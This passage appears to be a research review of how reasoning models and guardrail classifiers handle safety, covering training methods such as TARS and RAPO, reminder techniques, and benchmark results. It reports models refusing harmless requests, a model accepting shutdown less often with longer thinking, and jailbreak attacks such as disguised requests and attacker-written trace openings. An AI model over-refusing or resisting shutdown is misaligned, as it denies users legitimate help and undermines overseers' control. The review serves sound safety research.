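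In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning traces. Its F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, was 81.35 with traces and 81.42 without. Generating new traces changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of texts. Na used the same training collection as Chegini and colleagues and many of the same test sets, so the two studies are not fully independent. Na also warns that these tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve the scores.

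### Classifiers that read a policy

Reasoning may be more useful when the rules are new to the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from labeled examples. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the developer's policy, reasons about it and labels the text, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

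In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version labeled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy at once. GPT-5 with thinking scored 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI built the classifier from, scored 32.5%. The classifier has low, medium and high effort settings, but the report breaks down results by effort only for a general knowledge test in 14 languages. On that test, the larger version's average rose from 78.1% at low effort to 79.9% at medium and 80.9% at high. OpenAI cautions that the test does not directly measure classification. It remains unclear whether higher effort makes gpt-oss-safeguard classify more accurately or lowers its recall at strict limits.

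*SafePro* (2026), a test of AI agents doing professional work, offers some evidence that reasoning from a policy helps detect unsafe instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them, while Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed policy, detected 10.9%. But the researchers had written gpt-oss-safeguard a policy to match the test, which may account for much of the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

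### Drift over long traces

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they think. In one task, the researchers told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it thought at length. It kept returning to the puzzles, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

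The researchers also gave models 15 sets of questions about advanced AI risks. The clearest trend came from questions about being shut down, such as whether the model is okay with developers unplugging it in favor of a better assistant. As thinking increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1's stayed at 71 to 72%. Most results on the other sets were flat or too noisy to show a trend. Several models did worse with thinking than without it on questions about accepting changes to their goals, but thinking longer made little further difference.

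Sonnet 4's shift was in its multiple-choice answers about itself, and its longer traces often contained doubts about whether the preference was real. Giving such an answer is very different from resisting a shutdown. The researchers also varied the amount of thinking partly with words such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", which may have influenced the answers directly.

Results on newer models are mixed, and most concern ability rather than safety. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large data-analysis tasks, GPT-6 Astra improved at every step, from 33.3 at low effort to 51.8 at extra-high, but Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high. Some of that drop may have occurred because Qwen's runs filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, which no other model's runs did.

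A model's average score can rise with more thinking even as it does worse on some questions. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

The evidence most closely related to safety is mixed. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b gave biased answers less often at medium effort than at low, but its traces averaged only 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low, too short to reveal drift. In *SafeRBench* (2025), turning thinking on made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier and the middle-sized ones safer. None of these studies repeats the shutdown questions, so they can't show whether Sonnet 4's result holds for current models.

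Uniformly shortening the thinking budget would be a poor remedy for drift, since longer thinking moved Sonnet 4 and o3 in opposite directions. It would also remove the thinking that helped gpt-oss-120b recognize harmful requests scattered through long documents. Another of Gema and colleagues' tasks suggests an alternative. When Opus 4 predicted students' grades, longer thinking made it rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues did not test an equivalent for safety decisions, but it might be a clear statement of the rule with a few decided cases, which the model could return to as it thinks longer.

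### Delay and cost on harmless requests

Long deliberation about the safety of a plainly harmless request usually wastes time and money without changing the decision. Even on difficult work, the waste can be large. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 tokens per proof to about 10,400. The model's agreement with the correct verdicts stayed at 84%, while the cost of grading 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but the corrections and new errors canceled out. gpt-oss-120b did benefit, improving from 72% to 84% between its minimal and extra-high reasoning settings, so developers have to measure the benefit for each model.

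The obvious remedy for plainly harmless requests is a shorter thinking budget, but the system has to identify those requests first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning classifier should examine. The reasoning classifier sometimes runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait for it.

Suppose a fast check uses 1 unit of compute, a reasoning check uses 100, and the fast check sends 5% of requests on to the reasoning check. The average request then uses 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, compared with 100 if the reasoning check ran on every request. But the fast check may miss a well-disguised harmful request, which then never reaches the reasoning check that could have caught it.

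If reasoning took less compute, checking every request would be more practical. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces a safety classifier's written explanation with a short series of updates to its internal state, which cuts reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167.

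## Can a model be trained to match its thinking to the risk?

Developers can train a model to adjust how long it thinks, so that it handles clear-cut requests quickly and spends longer on those that are hard to judge. This differs from sending only suspicious requests to a slower check, which controls the amount of thinking from outside the model. One training method, TARS, leaves length out of the reward and relies on a mix of requests to teach the model when to think longer. Another, RAPO, directly rewards the model for writing an amount of safety reasoning that suits the request.

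### TARS: a mix of requests and two rewards

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS) to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that answers without a reasoning trace.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four traces and answers for each of 1,000 harmful requests, and about 3,600 examples remained after the researchers removed those with empty traces. They used a low learning rate and only three passes through the data so that the model would learn the habit of reasoning while its traces stayed varied. The examples didn't have to be perfectly safe. Heavier fine-tuning made the model's reasoning more uniform, which reduced the variety available to reinforcement learning and led to a worse balance between safety and refusals.

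In the second stage, Kim and colleagues assembled 2,000 requests for reinforcement learning. They tried five mixtures, in which 10 to 90% of the requests were harmful. Some of the harmful requests were attacks they had developed against their own fine-tuned model. Half of the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, and the other half were suspicious-looking ones from OR-Bench. The researchers call the OR-Bench requests "ambiguous", but they treat them all as harmless in training, and none is ambiguous in the way the firework question is.

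Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The model writes eight responses to each request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score is

$$r = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ r_n & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases} \qquad r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1-m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_n = \sigma(g)$$

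Here $m$ is the highest score, from 0 to 1, that a moderation tool gives the answer in any category of harm. For harmless requests, a separate model gives the answer a rating, $g$, for how well it does the task, and $\sigma$ maps $g$ to the range from 0 to 1. The format score $r_f$ is 1 if the response opens and closes its trace correctly and 0 otherwise.

If an answer to a harmful request scores 0.35 for violence and less in every other category, its reward is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, while a refusal whose highest score is 0.04 gets the full reward of 1. On a harmless request, a useful answer with a rating of 1.5 gets $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, and a refusal with a rating of −2 gets 0.12.

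### Why harmful requests alone destroyed the thinking

Neither reward depends on the length or content of the trace. On a harmful request, a refusal after one line of thought earns as much as a refusal after a page, and so does a blank answer. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on harmful requests alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model had reverted to the shortest traces it had seen during fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data included empty traces, the model stopped thinking, so the researchers removed those traces.

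For example, two models trained only on harmful requests refused to answer "How do I shoot a goal in football?" One left its reasoning trace empty, and the other reasoned briefly that instructions might lead to injuries. Such a model can do perfectly in training by refusing everything, which requires no reasoning. Once all eight responses to a request are refusals, they get the same score, so training doesn't favor the more thoughtful ones.

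This strategy stops working when the training data includes harmless requests, because refusing those scores badly. The model then has to tell the two kinds of request apart. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests thought for longer about the football question and answered it. Traces generally became longer as the share of harmless requests rose, although some of the extra length may be ordinary planning, since explaining how to do something takes more preparation than refusing.

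Kim and colleagues tested their models on 400 harmful requests under four kinds of attack, and on XSTest's harmless questions. TARS balanced safety and helpfulness better than either fine-tuning on reasoning traces or reinforcement learning without traces. The comparison with reinforcement learning is more useful because both methods used the same rewards and requests and differed mainly in the reasoning. But reinforcement learning without traces also beat fine-tuning with them, so much of the benefit came from reinforcement learning. In one attack, a second model rewrites the request until a version works. Among responses with a properly closed trace, the TARS model resisted this attack 94% of the time and the fine-tuned model 73%.

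### Does the length follow the ambiguity?

To see whether TARS had taught the model to adjust its thinking, Kim and colleagues measured its traces on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in four broad categories. The last column is the first number divided by the second.

| Category | Thinking tokens | Answer tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 306 | 249 | 1.2 |
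| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 | 1.2 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 | 0.8 |

The researchers conclude that the model thinks least about clear-cut harm and most about unclear cases. In one supporting example, a user asked about removing a driver-assistance system from a car, and the model considered the law, the need for a professional and the user's possible reasons.

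The averages are weaker evidence than the example. Answers in the advice category are almost four times as long as answers about hate speech, so the model may think longer there because it has more to plan. Hate speech gets the most thinking relative to the length of the answer. The token counts also don't separate safety reasoning from work on the task. The researchers report no figures for the same model before reinforcement learning, and it might already have written more about advice than about hate speech. A stronger test would keep the task fixed and change only how clear its purpose is, as Uppaal and colleagues did with their sets of benign, dual-use and malicious requests.

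Training may also have improved the model's judgment before it starts to think. Kim and colleagues compared internal states for attacks and harmless look-alikes, and found that even before the trace began, the two groups were further apart in the TARS model than in the models trained by other methods. They measured this on a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but the result fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the first token of thinking already predicts most outcomes. Ri and colleagues suspect that mixing harmful and harmless requests, or rewarding correct final decisions, may not be enough to produce real deliberation.

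### RAPO: a reward for the amount of safety reasoning

*RAPO* (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) rewards the safety reasoning itself. Its researchers had found that models wrote relatively less safety reasoning as harmful requests were disguised more elaborately, and they wanted a training signal to reverse that. Rewarding safety reasoning requires finding it in the trace, which is slow if it can appear anywhere, so they taught the model to put it first, in its own paragraph. This also makes the model consider harm before it starts on the task.

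The fine-tuning stage uses 400 harmful requests, labeled by how well they are disguised, and 400 harmless ones. For each request, the researchers instruct the model to write a safety analysis whose length suits the label. The model then continues from that analysis to a full response. The researchers train it on the result, with no stronger model involved at any step.

In reinforcement learning, a judge reads the request and the opening paragraph. It first assigns the request a level and then decides whether the paragraph is adequate for that level. The judge's instructions give these rules:

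| Level | Kind of request | Typical length of request | Adequate safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, whether harmful or harmless | 1 sentence | 2–4 sentences |
| 2 | Indirect, such as role-play or a hypothetical | 2–3 sentences | 5–8 sentences |
| 3 or higher | Complex, such as code, ciphers or many steps | More than 4 sentences | More than 8 sentences |

Adequate reasoning scores +1. Reasoning that is too shallow or excessive scores 0, and a paragraph that isn't a proper safety analysis scores −1. A second judgment gives the final answer +1 or −1, depending on whether the model refused a harmful request or helped with a harmless one. The total is the sum of the two:

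$$A = R(\text{safety reasoning}) + G(\text{answer})$$

Take a request for a scam email wrapped in a three-sentence role-play, which is level 2. The possible totals are:

| Safety reasoning | Score for reasoning | Total if the model refuses | Total if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Six sentences | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Twelve sentences | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Not a safety analysis | −1 | 0 | −2 |

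Suppose the model writes four responses, with totals of 2, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 0.75, so training strongly reinforces the refusal that followed an adequate analysis and only slightly reinforces the two refusals that followed a single sentence. In the table, writing the scam email after six sentences of suitable analysis scores 0, the same as refusing without a safety analysis, even though most developers would much prefer the refusal.

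### What RAPO achieved

The researchers trained three small reasoning models and compared RAPO with several other methods, most of which used the same training requests. These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The first three numeric columns show harmful-compliance rates, and the SORRY-Bench results are for its disguised version.

| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | WildJailbreak | XSTest questions answered | MMLU-Pro |
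|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 16.6% | 62.3% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 9.5% | 11.6% | 38.5% | 95.2% | 61.6% |
| TARS | 5.5% | 10.6% | 35.3% | 92.0% | 60.9% |
| STAR-1 | 1.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 90.0% | 60.1% |
| RAPO | 0.0% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 90.4% | 60.3% |

RAPO made the model much less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests, while increasing refusals about as much as TARS and STAR-1 did. On WildJailbreak, harmful compliance also fell from 70.9% to 15.8% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 68.7% to 5.6% in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

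The WildJailbreak test favors RAPO in two ways. Three quarters of the harmful requests in RAPO's reinforcement learning came from the same project as the test, so the model had practiced on similar disguises. The grader also read the trace as well as the answer, which helps a method that puts safety reasoning first. The drop on SORRY-Bench, from 16.6% to 2.7%, is better evidence that the training carries over to other disguises.

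RAPO also increased refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. If 100 of 1,000 requests were harmful and all the requests resembled those in the two tests, RAPO would prevent 55 harmful answers and add 79 needless refusals. That would be worthwhile if a harmful answer were at least one and a half times as bad as a needless refusal. If only 10 requests were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be about 16 times as bad. Most harmless requests look less suspicious than XSTest's, so the real number of needless refusals should be lower. Most harmful requests are also less well disguised than WildJailbreak's, so RAPO would have fewer harmful answers to prevent.

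Attackers who adapt to the model still succeed fairly often. RAPO reduced Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful compliance to 0% on the plain requests in JailbreakBench, another public test set. When an attacking model could rewrite those requests, the rate was 17% with one attack method and 19% with another. A competing approach that trains models to infer the user's intent had a rate of 14% against the first method.

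### Which part of the training did the work

In tests that retrained Qwen3-1.7B with parts of the recipe removed, fine-tuning alone, before any reward, cut harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 70.9% to 36.1%, almost two thirds of the total improvement. Teaching the model to begin with a safety analysis therefore contributed more than the later scoring.

Most of the remaining gain came from the reward for making the right decision in the final answer. The reward for adequate reasoning, the novel part of RAPO, did little alone and seems to help mainly when added to that ordinary reward.

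Training on harmless requests alone left the rate at 37.2%, and training on harmful ones alone lowered it to 14.7%, slightly better than the full mixture's 15.8%. This seems to conflict with the TARS result. RAPO's reward for the trace may have prevented a similar collapse, because a model that stops analyzing requests loses points. But the published ablations don't include XSTest, which would reveal a habit of refusing everything. They show only a loss of about one point on MMLU-Pro compared with the full mixture, and that test contains few questions a model would be likely to refuse.

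### What the judge counts as risk

The judge in RAPO is the original version of the model under training, working from written instructions. This makes the method inexpensive to run and independent of outside models, but it also means that a 1.7-billion-parameter model that carried out most disguised requests had to recognize disguises to train itself. There is some reason to think it could, since Yong and Bach found that models which complied with harmful requests could nearly always label them unsafe when asked directly. Still, a model that misses a disguise when answering a request may also miss it when judging.

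A more serious problem is that the levels measure how elaborate a request is, not how much harm it could do. A one-sentence request for a nerve agent is level 1, and a long role-play that ends in a mild insult is level 2 or 3. This is partly reasonable, since a plain request for a nerve agent needs little thought, and disguise makes the model more likely to be wrong. But thinking is also more valuable when an error would do more harm, and RAPO's reward doesn't account for that. Under these levels, a harmless programming request several paragraphs long requires more than eight sentences of safety analysis before the model starts on the code.

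Under these rules, a careful response to the firework question would score poorly. The question is one sentence long, so it counts as level 1, which allows at most four sentences of safety reasoning. A six-sentence analysis that considered explosives, lawful displays and safer sources of information would count as excessive and score 0. The cautious, general answer that OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages would get −1 whether the researchers had labeled the question harmful or harmless. Only a refusal earns +1 on a question labeled harmful, and the judge's instructions treat a partial answer to a harmless question as unhelpful. TARS is more lenient, because its safety reward accepts any answer without harmful content.

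RAPO only partly taught Qwen3-8B to adjust its reasoning to the risk, by the judge's standard. At the end of training, the judge rated 39% of the model's safety analyses adequate, 54% too shallow and 6.5% excessive. Yet the same model carried out only 7.4% of WildJailbreak requests. Either many refusals need less analysis than the rules require, or the judge was too strict.

Part of the strictness may come from mismatched instructions. For fine-tuning, the researchers asked for four to six sentences at level 2 and at least eight at level 3. The judge's instructions require at least five at level 2 and more than eight at level 3, so a model could follow its fine-tuning and still fall short by writing four sentences at level 2 or eight at level 3.

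The results for the other two models are inconclusive. The judge rated 78% of the DeepSeek model's analyses adequate and 22% of Qwen3-1.7B's, but the judge was an earlier version of the model being judged, so the percentages aren't comparable. The paper also doesn't report how long the analyses were at each level after training, which is the most direct measure of whether the model had learned to match its thinking to the request.

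### Rewarding what the reasoning covers

A reward based on sentence counts encourages padding, since a model can reach nine sentences by repeating one concern. Some recipes from the second half of 2026 base the reward on content instead. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, reward a model for recognizing harm early in its trace as well as for a safe answer. When assessing traces, they count a sentence as safety-aware only if it identifies the harmful intent and refuses, stops or redirects because of it. Their automated judge agreed with human reviewers 95% of the time.

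They also test a weakness that could affect RAPO. If an attacker can write the opening words of the trace, the model may never produce a safety analysis there. In one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the trace and the answer conflicted on safety in 3% of responses to StrongREJECT. When an attacker supplied the opening, the figure rose to 33%, mostly because the reasoning became less safe. Zhou and colleagues therefore begin half of their training examples with a misleading opening, so that the model learns to recover.

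*SAVeR²* checks safety reasoning against a list made for each request. One model writes down in advance what a good analysis of that request should include, what harmful content might appear, and what safe advice would be useful. A different model then scores the response, and the total reward is

$$R = S + aN + bC + cU$$

The four parts reward a proper safety assessment ($S$), the absence of harmful content in both trace and answer ($N$), consistency between the two ($C$), and useful advice alongside a refusal ($U$). The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set their relative weights. Two sentences that cover every point on the list could score as well as ten, so this scoring comes closer to detecting underthinking than a sentence count does. But *SAVeR²* provides these lists only for harmful requests. It gives the model no comparable credit for recognizing why a suspicious request is harmless, which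 judging the firework question also requires.

Kim and Kumar, who both worked on TARS, also score the trace and the answer separately. They reward the trace for exploring harmful interpretations of a harmful request, and the answer for being safe. They want the model to examine what could go wrong without being led into a harmful answer. Their main measure combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless questions. The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for TARS-style training on the same data and 0.909 for a larger TARS model. These differences are modest, and a model can score fairly well by doing only one of the two things measured, since one that refused everything would score 0.71. The method also deliberately puts more harmful text in the trace, which makes it a poor choice wherever users can read the trace.

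### Estimating whether more thinking helps

None of these recipes tests whether a longer trace would have improved the decision on a particular request. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does this for general reasoning. During training, the model answers each question several times, and the method sorts the responses by length. The reward for that question favors longer responses if they are right more often, shorter ones if those do better, and neither if there is no clear difference. The estimate of whether length helps comes from responses that training needs anyway, and it changes as the model improves.

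Applied to safety, this method would replace RAPO's fixed sentence counts with measured thinking budgets. A disguised request that the model refuses only after long thought would get a longer budget, and a harmless question that it refuses when it thinks too long would get a shorter one. The method depends on knowing which responses are correct, so it could work for requests with clear labels. For the firework question, someone would first have to decide what counts as a good answer.

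### Letting an agent decide when to check

The clearest measurements of thinking matched to risk come from AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave agents an optional block for safety reasoning that they could open before any action. A judge compares pairs of attempts at the same task and prefers the safer and more appropriate one. There is no reward for opening the block, and a turn of $L$ tokens loses

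$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

A 600-token turn therefore loses half a point, whatever the risk. This pressure toward brevity could be dangerous if nothing else protected safety. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that models trained to save computation by skipping some of their layers gave more harmful responses than the original models.

The test tasks come in harmful and harmless pairs that differ only in intent, so they allow a cleaner comparison than TARS's topics do. The table shows the average number of tokens per turn in the safety block before and after training, followed by the share of tasks the agent refused.

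| Model | Safety tokens, harmless tasks | Safety tokens, harmful tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 36 | 17 → 37 | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 15 → 0 | 88 → about 0 | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% |
| Phi-4 | 37 → 11 | 57 → 81 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% |

Only Phi-4 learned to vary its safety reasoning with the risk, writing about seven times as much for harmful tasks as for harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the same amount for both. Qwen3-4B almost never opened the separate safety-reasoning block and kept any safety reasoning in its ordinary trace.

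Yet Phi-4 was also the model whose safety got worse. It refused far fewer harmless tasks, an improvement, but also fewer harmful ones. Attacks through instructions planted in the user's prompt succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%. Qwen2.5-7B became safer without matching its thinking to the risk at all. Evidently, the amount of safety reasoning can follow the risk closely whether a model's decisions become safer or less safe.

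The block itself does seem to help. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the agent refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% with it. A separate place for safety reasoning may prompt the model to consider harm when it acts, even if the amount it writes there hardly varies.

A model can also check too often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, let a model decide when to look up written safety rules as it reasons. Reinforcement learning tended to make the model consult the rules by default, so they added a correction to the training to counteract this.

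Agarwal and colleagues trained most of their models only once and did not test the length penalty separately, so they can't say whether the penalty caused Phi-4's selectivity. In six repeat runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%. Phi-4's six-point fall could therefore be due to chance, although its resistance to planted instructions also weakened.

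## Do reminders and safety training produce real deliberation?

Whoever runs a model can make it consider harm without retraining it, by inserting text into its reasoning trace as the trace is generated. The text can go in at the start, at regular intervals, or when the model seems to be settling on a course of action.

### Reminders while the model thinks

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) start the trace with "Let's think about safety first" and let the model continue. They either fine-tune the model to write this sentence when a request is harmful or insert it before every trace without fine-tuning. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, insertion alone cut the average harmfulness score on two sets of requests from 45% to 18% and lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests by less than one point.

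The reminder's wording and position both matter. When Jeung and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to open with "I think it's a harmful request" instead, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 90% to 48%, because the model stopped reasoning and refused to solve problems. With the SafePath sentence, accuracy fell only to 84%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a reminder at the end of the trace left the harmfulness score 30 points higher than one at the start, which fits the evidence that decisions form early. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* also finds that early reminders are enough. Jeung and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look harmful, so their results don't show whether the method causes over-refusal.

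*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) introduces Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), which pauses the model every 32 tokens and asks it whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. If the model gives "harmful" the higher probability, the system deletes everything written since the last check it passed, and the model tries again. On one set of harmful requests, a single check cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful-compliance rate from 77% to 11%, and checking throughout cut it to 6%. Because each check takes time, the researchers also trained a small network to predict how many checks a response needs. This was safer and faster than checking every response once.

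PSR can catch only what the model recognizes as harmful. When attackers hid their requests in program code, 61% of attacks still succeeded, even with checks throughout the answer. These experiments used ordinary models, so the checks covered answers and not thinking traces.

### SafeRemind and the entropy trigger

SafeRemind chooses its moment by measuring how certain the model is about its next token. The measure is entropy:

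$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If both have 50%, it is 0.69.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, argue that a reminder is most useful when the model is confident. They found that passages in which a model questions itself, for instance by asking whether a request breaks a safety policy, were common in safe responses and nearly absent from unsafe ones. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, averaged 1.30 just before these passages and 1.47 before other passages. The researchers conclude that models question themselves after committing to a course, and that a drop in entropy marks the commitment. Their method, SafeRemind, therefore checks the entropy at each line break. If it is below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a one-sentence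 reminder to reconsider whether the request is harmful, by default at most once per trace.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Reminder | Safe answers to JailbreakBench | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4% | 88% |
| When entropy drops | 90% | 19% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 32% | 80% |

SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 45.0% to 90.5%. It clearly works as a safety measure for this model, but it also leads to refusals of harmless questions, such as what kind of drug crack is. The case for the entropy trigger is weaker, because entropy only measures certainty about the next token. A model can give a high probability to starting its next line with "First" before its reasoning has settled how to respond to the request. The table also doesn't include a test with one reminder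 at a random point, which would show whether the timing matters or whether fewer reminders simply cause fewer refusals.

### Four more training methods

SafeKey (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recognize danger in the first sentence after it restates the request, because that sentence usually shows whether the response will be safe. R1-ACT fine-tunes a model on traces that include an explicit assessment of harm. ThinkSafe steers a model into writing its own refusals of harmful requests, filters out unsafe responses, and trains the model on the rest. STAIR teaches a model a structured form of safety reasoning, then searches through alternative continuations and trains the model to prefer the better ones.

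SafeKey examines 148 restatements of disguised requests, taken from traces in which the requests had fooled a model trained on STAR-1. Shown only its own restatement, the same model judged 80% of the requests unsafe. All the requests were harmful, so a model that tended to call any request unsafe would also score well. Still, the model seems often to have had the information it needed and not used it. SafeKey therefore hides the original request for part of the training, so the model has to write the decisive sentence from its restatement alone.

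In a 7-billion-parameter model, SafeKey cut the average rate of harmful responses from 52% to 18%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut it to 26%. But the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered also fell, from 94% to 70% with SafeKey and to 77% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Nine methods on four models

Ri and colleagues compared these seven methods, along with STAR-1 and RAPO, on the four models from their probe experiments. They used the version of SafePath that needs no training. For three of the models, the table lists harmful compliance first and over-refusal second.

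| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
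| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

No method reduced both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests in any of the four models. Most reduced one error and increased the other. ThinkSafe made Qwen3-8B much less likely to comply with harmful requests but much more likely to refuse harmless ones, while STAR-1 had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b. Some methods increased both errors, including R1-ACT in three models and RAPO in two.

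With the reminders, Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The choice of requests helps explain this, because the harmless ones look suspicious and most of the harmful ones look innocent. A model that becomes warier of suspicious wording will therefore mostly refuse the harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues' conclusion that the methods mostly shift refusals between harmful and harmless requests is too strong for some of the results. RAPO raised safety calibration from 0.07 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.08 to 0.32 in the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, where it cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% and raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%. ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's calibration to 0.25, and all three reminders raised Olmo's to about 0.2. Qwen3-8B refused so few harmless requests to begin with that almost any effective method would have raised its over-refusal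 rate.

Calibration can also rise because a model has become more cautious, without getting better at telling requests apart. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two with the measure

$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate on harmful requests}) - z(\text{refusal rate on harmless requests})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. If the model's suspicion of each kind of request follows a bell curve of the same width, a model that merely refuses more readily keeps the same $d'$. With RAPO, $d'$ rises from 0.43 to 0.78 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 in Olmo. By this measure, RAPO did make these two models better at telling the requests apart. Part of the gain may again reflect RAPO's practice on WildJailbreak, the source of four fifths of the harmful test requests.

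STAR-1 lowered gpt-oss-20b's $d'$ from 0.76 to 0.47, so a change in caution alone can't explain its effect. Fine-tuning on another model's traces may have damaged the safety training OpenAI had already given the model. SafeKey, which uses much of the same data, had nearly the same effect, but ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own traces, did not.

### Fewer changes of direction

Ri and colleagues also repeated their sentence analysis with the three reminder methods. For each method and model, they counted how often the trace changed direction between refusing and complying, and how many of those changes affected the answer. The counts were lower than the original models' in 22 of 24 comparisons. In Phi-4-Reasoning, PSR reduced changes of direction by 95%. The reminders seem to have made the traces more one-sided, although they were meant to make the models reconsider.

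A lower count does not always mean less deliberation, however. The count can't measure the effect of an opening sentence, such as SafePath's reminder. It also misses the corrections that PSR is meant to produce, because PSR deletes the passages it rejects. If the model starts to comply, fails a check, and then writes a refusal, the finished trace doesn't show the change of direction.

Training had mixed effects. ThinkSafe and STAIR reduced changes of direction, both those that affected the answer and those that didn't, and left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before. STAR-1 and SafeKey made the outcome harder to predict from the first token. They also reduced the total number of changes but largely preserved the few that affected the answer. Ri and colleagues don't place RAPO in either group, although it produced the largest gains in calibration.

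### Why the developers' results look better

The developers' own tests often show the same trade-off, but with a smaller increase in refusals of harmless questions. SafeRemind, SafeKey and RAPO all increased these refusals in their original experiments. The refusal results differ most between studies for RAPO. In its own paper, Qwen3-8B carried out 7.4% of WildJailbreak requests and refused 9.6% of harmless XSTest questions after training, while Ri and colleagues report 34.7% and 35.0%, respectively.

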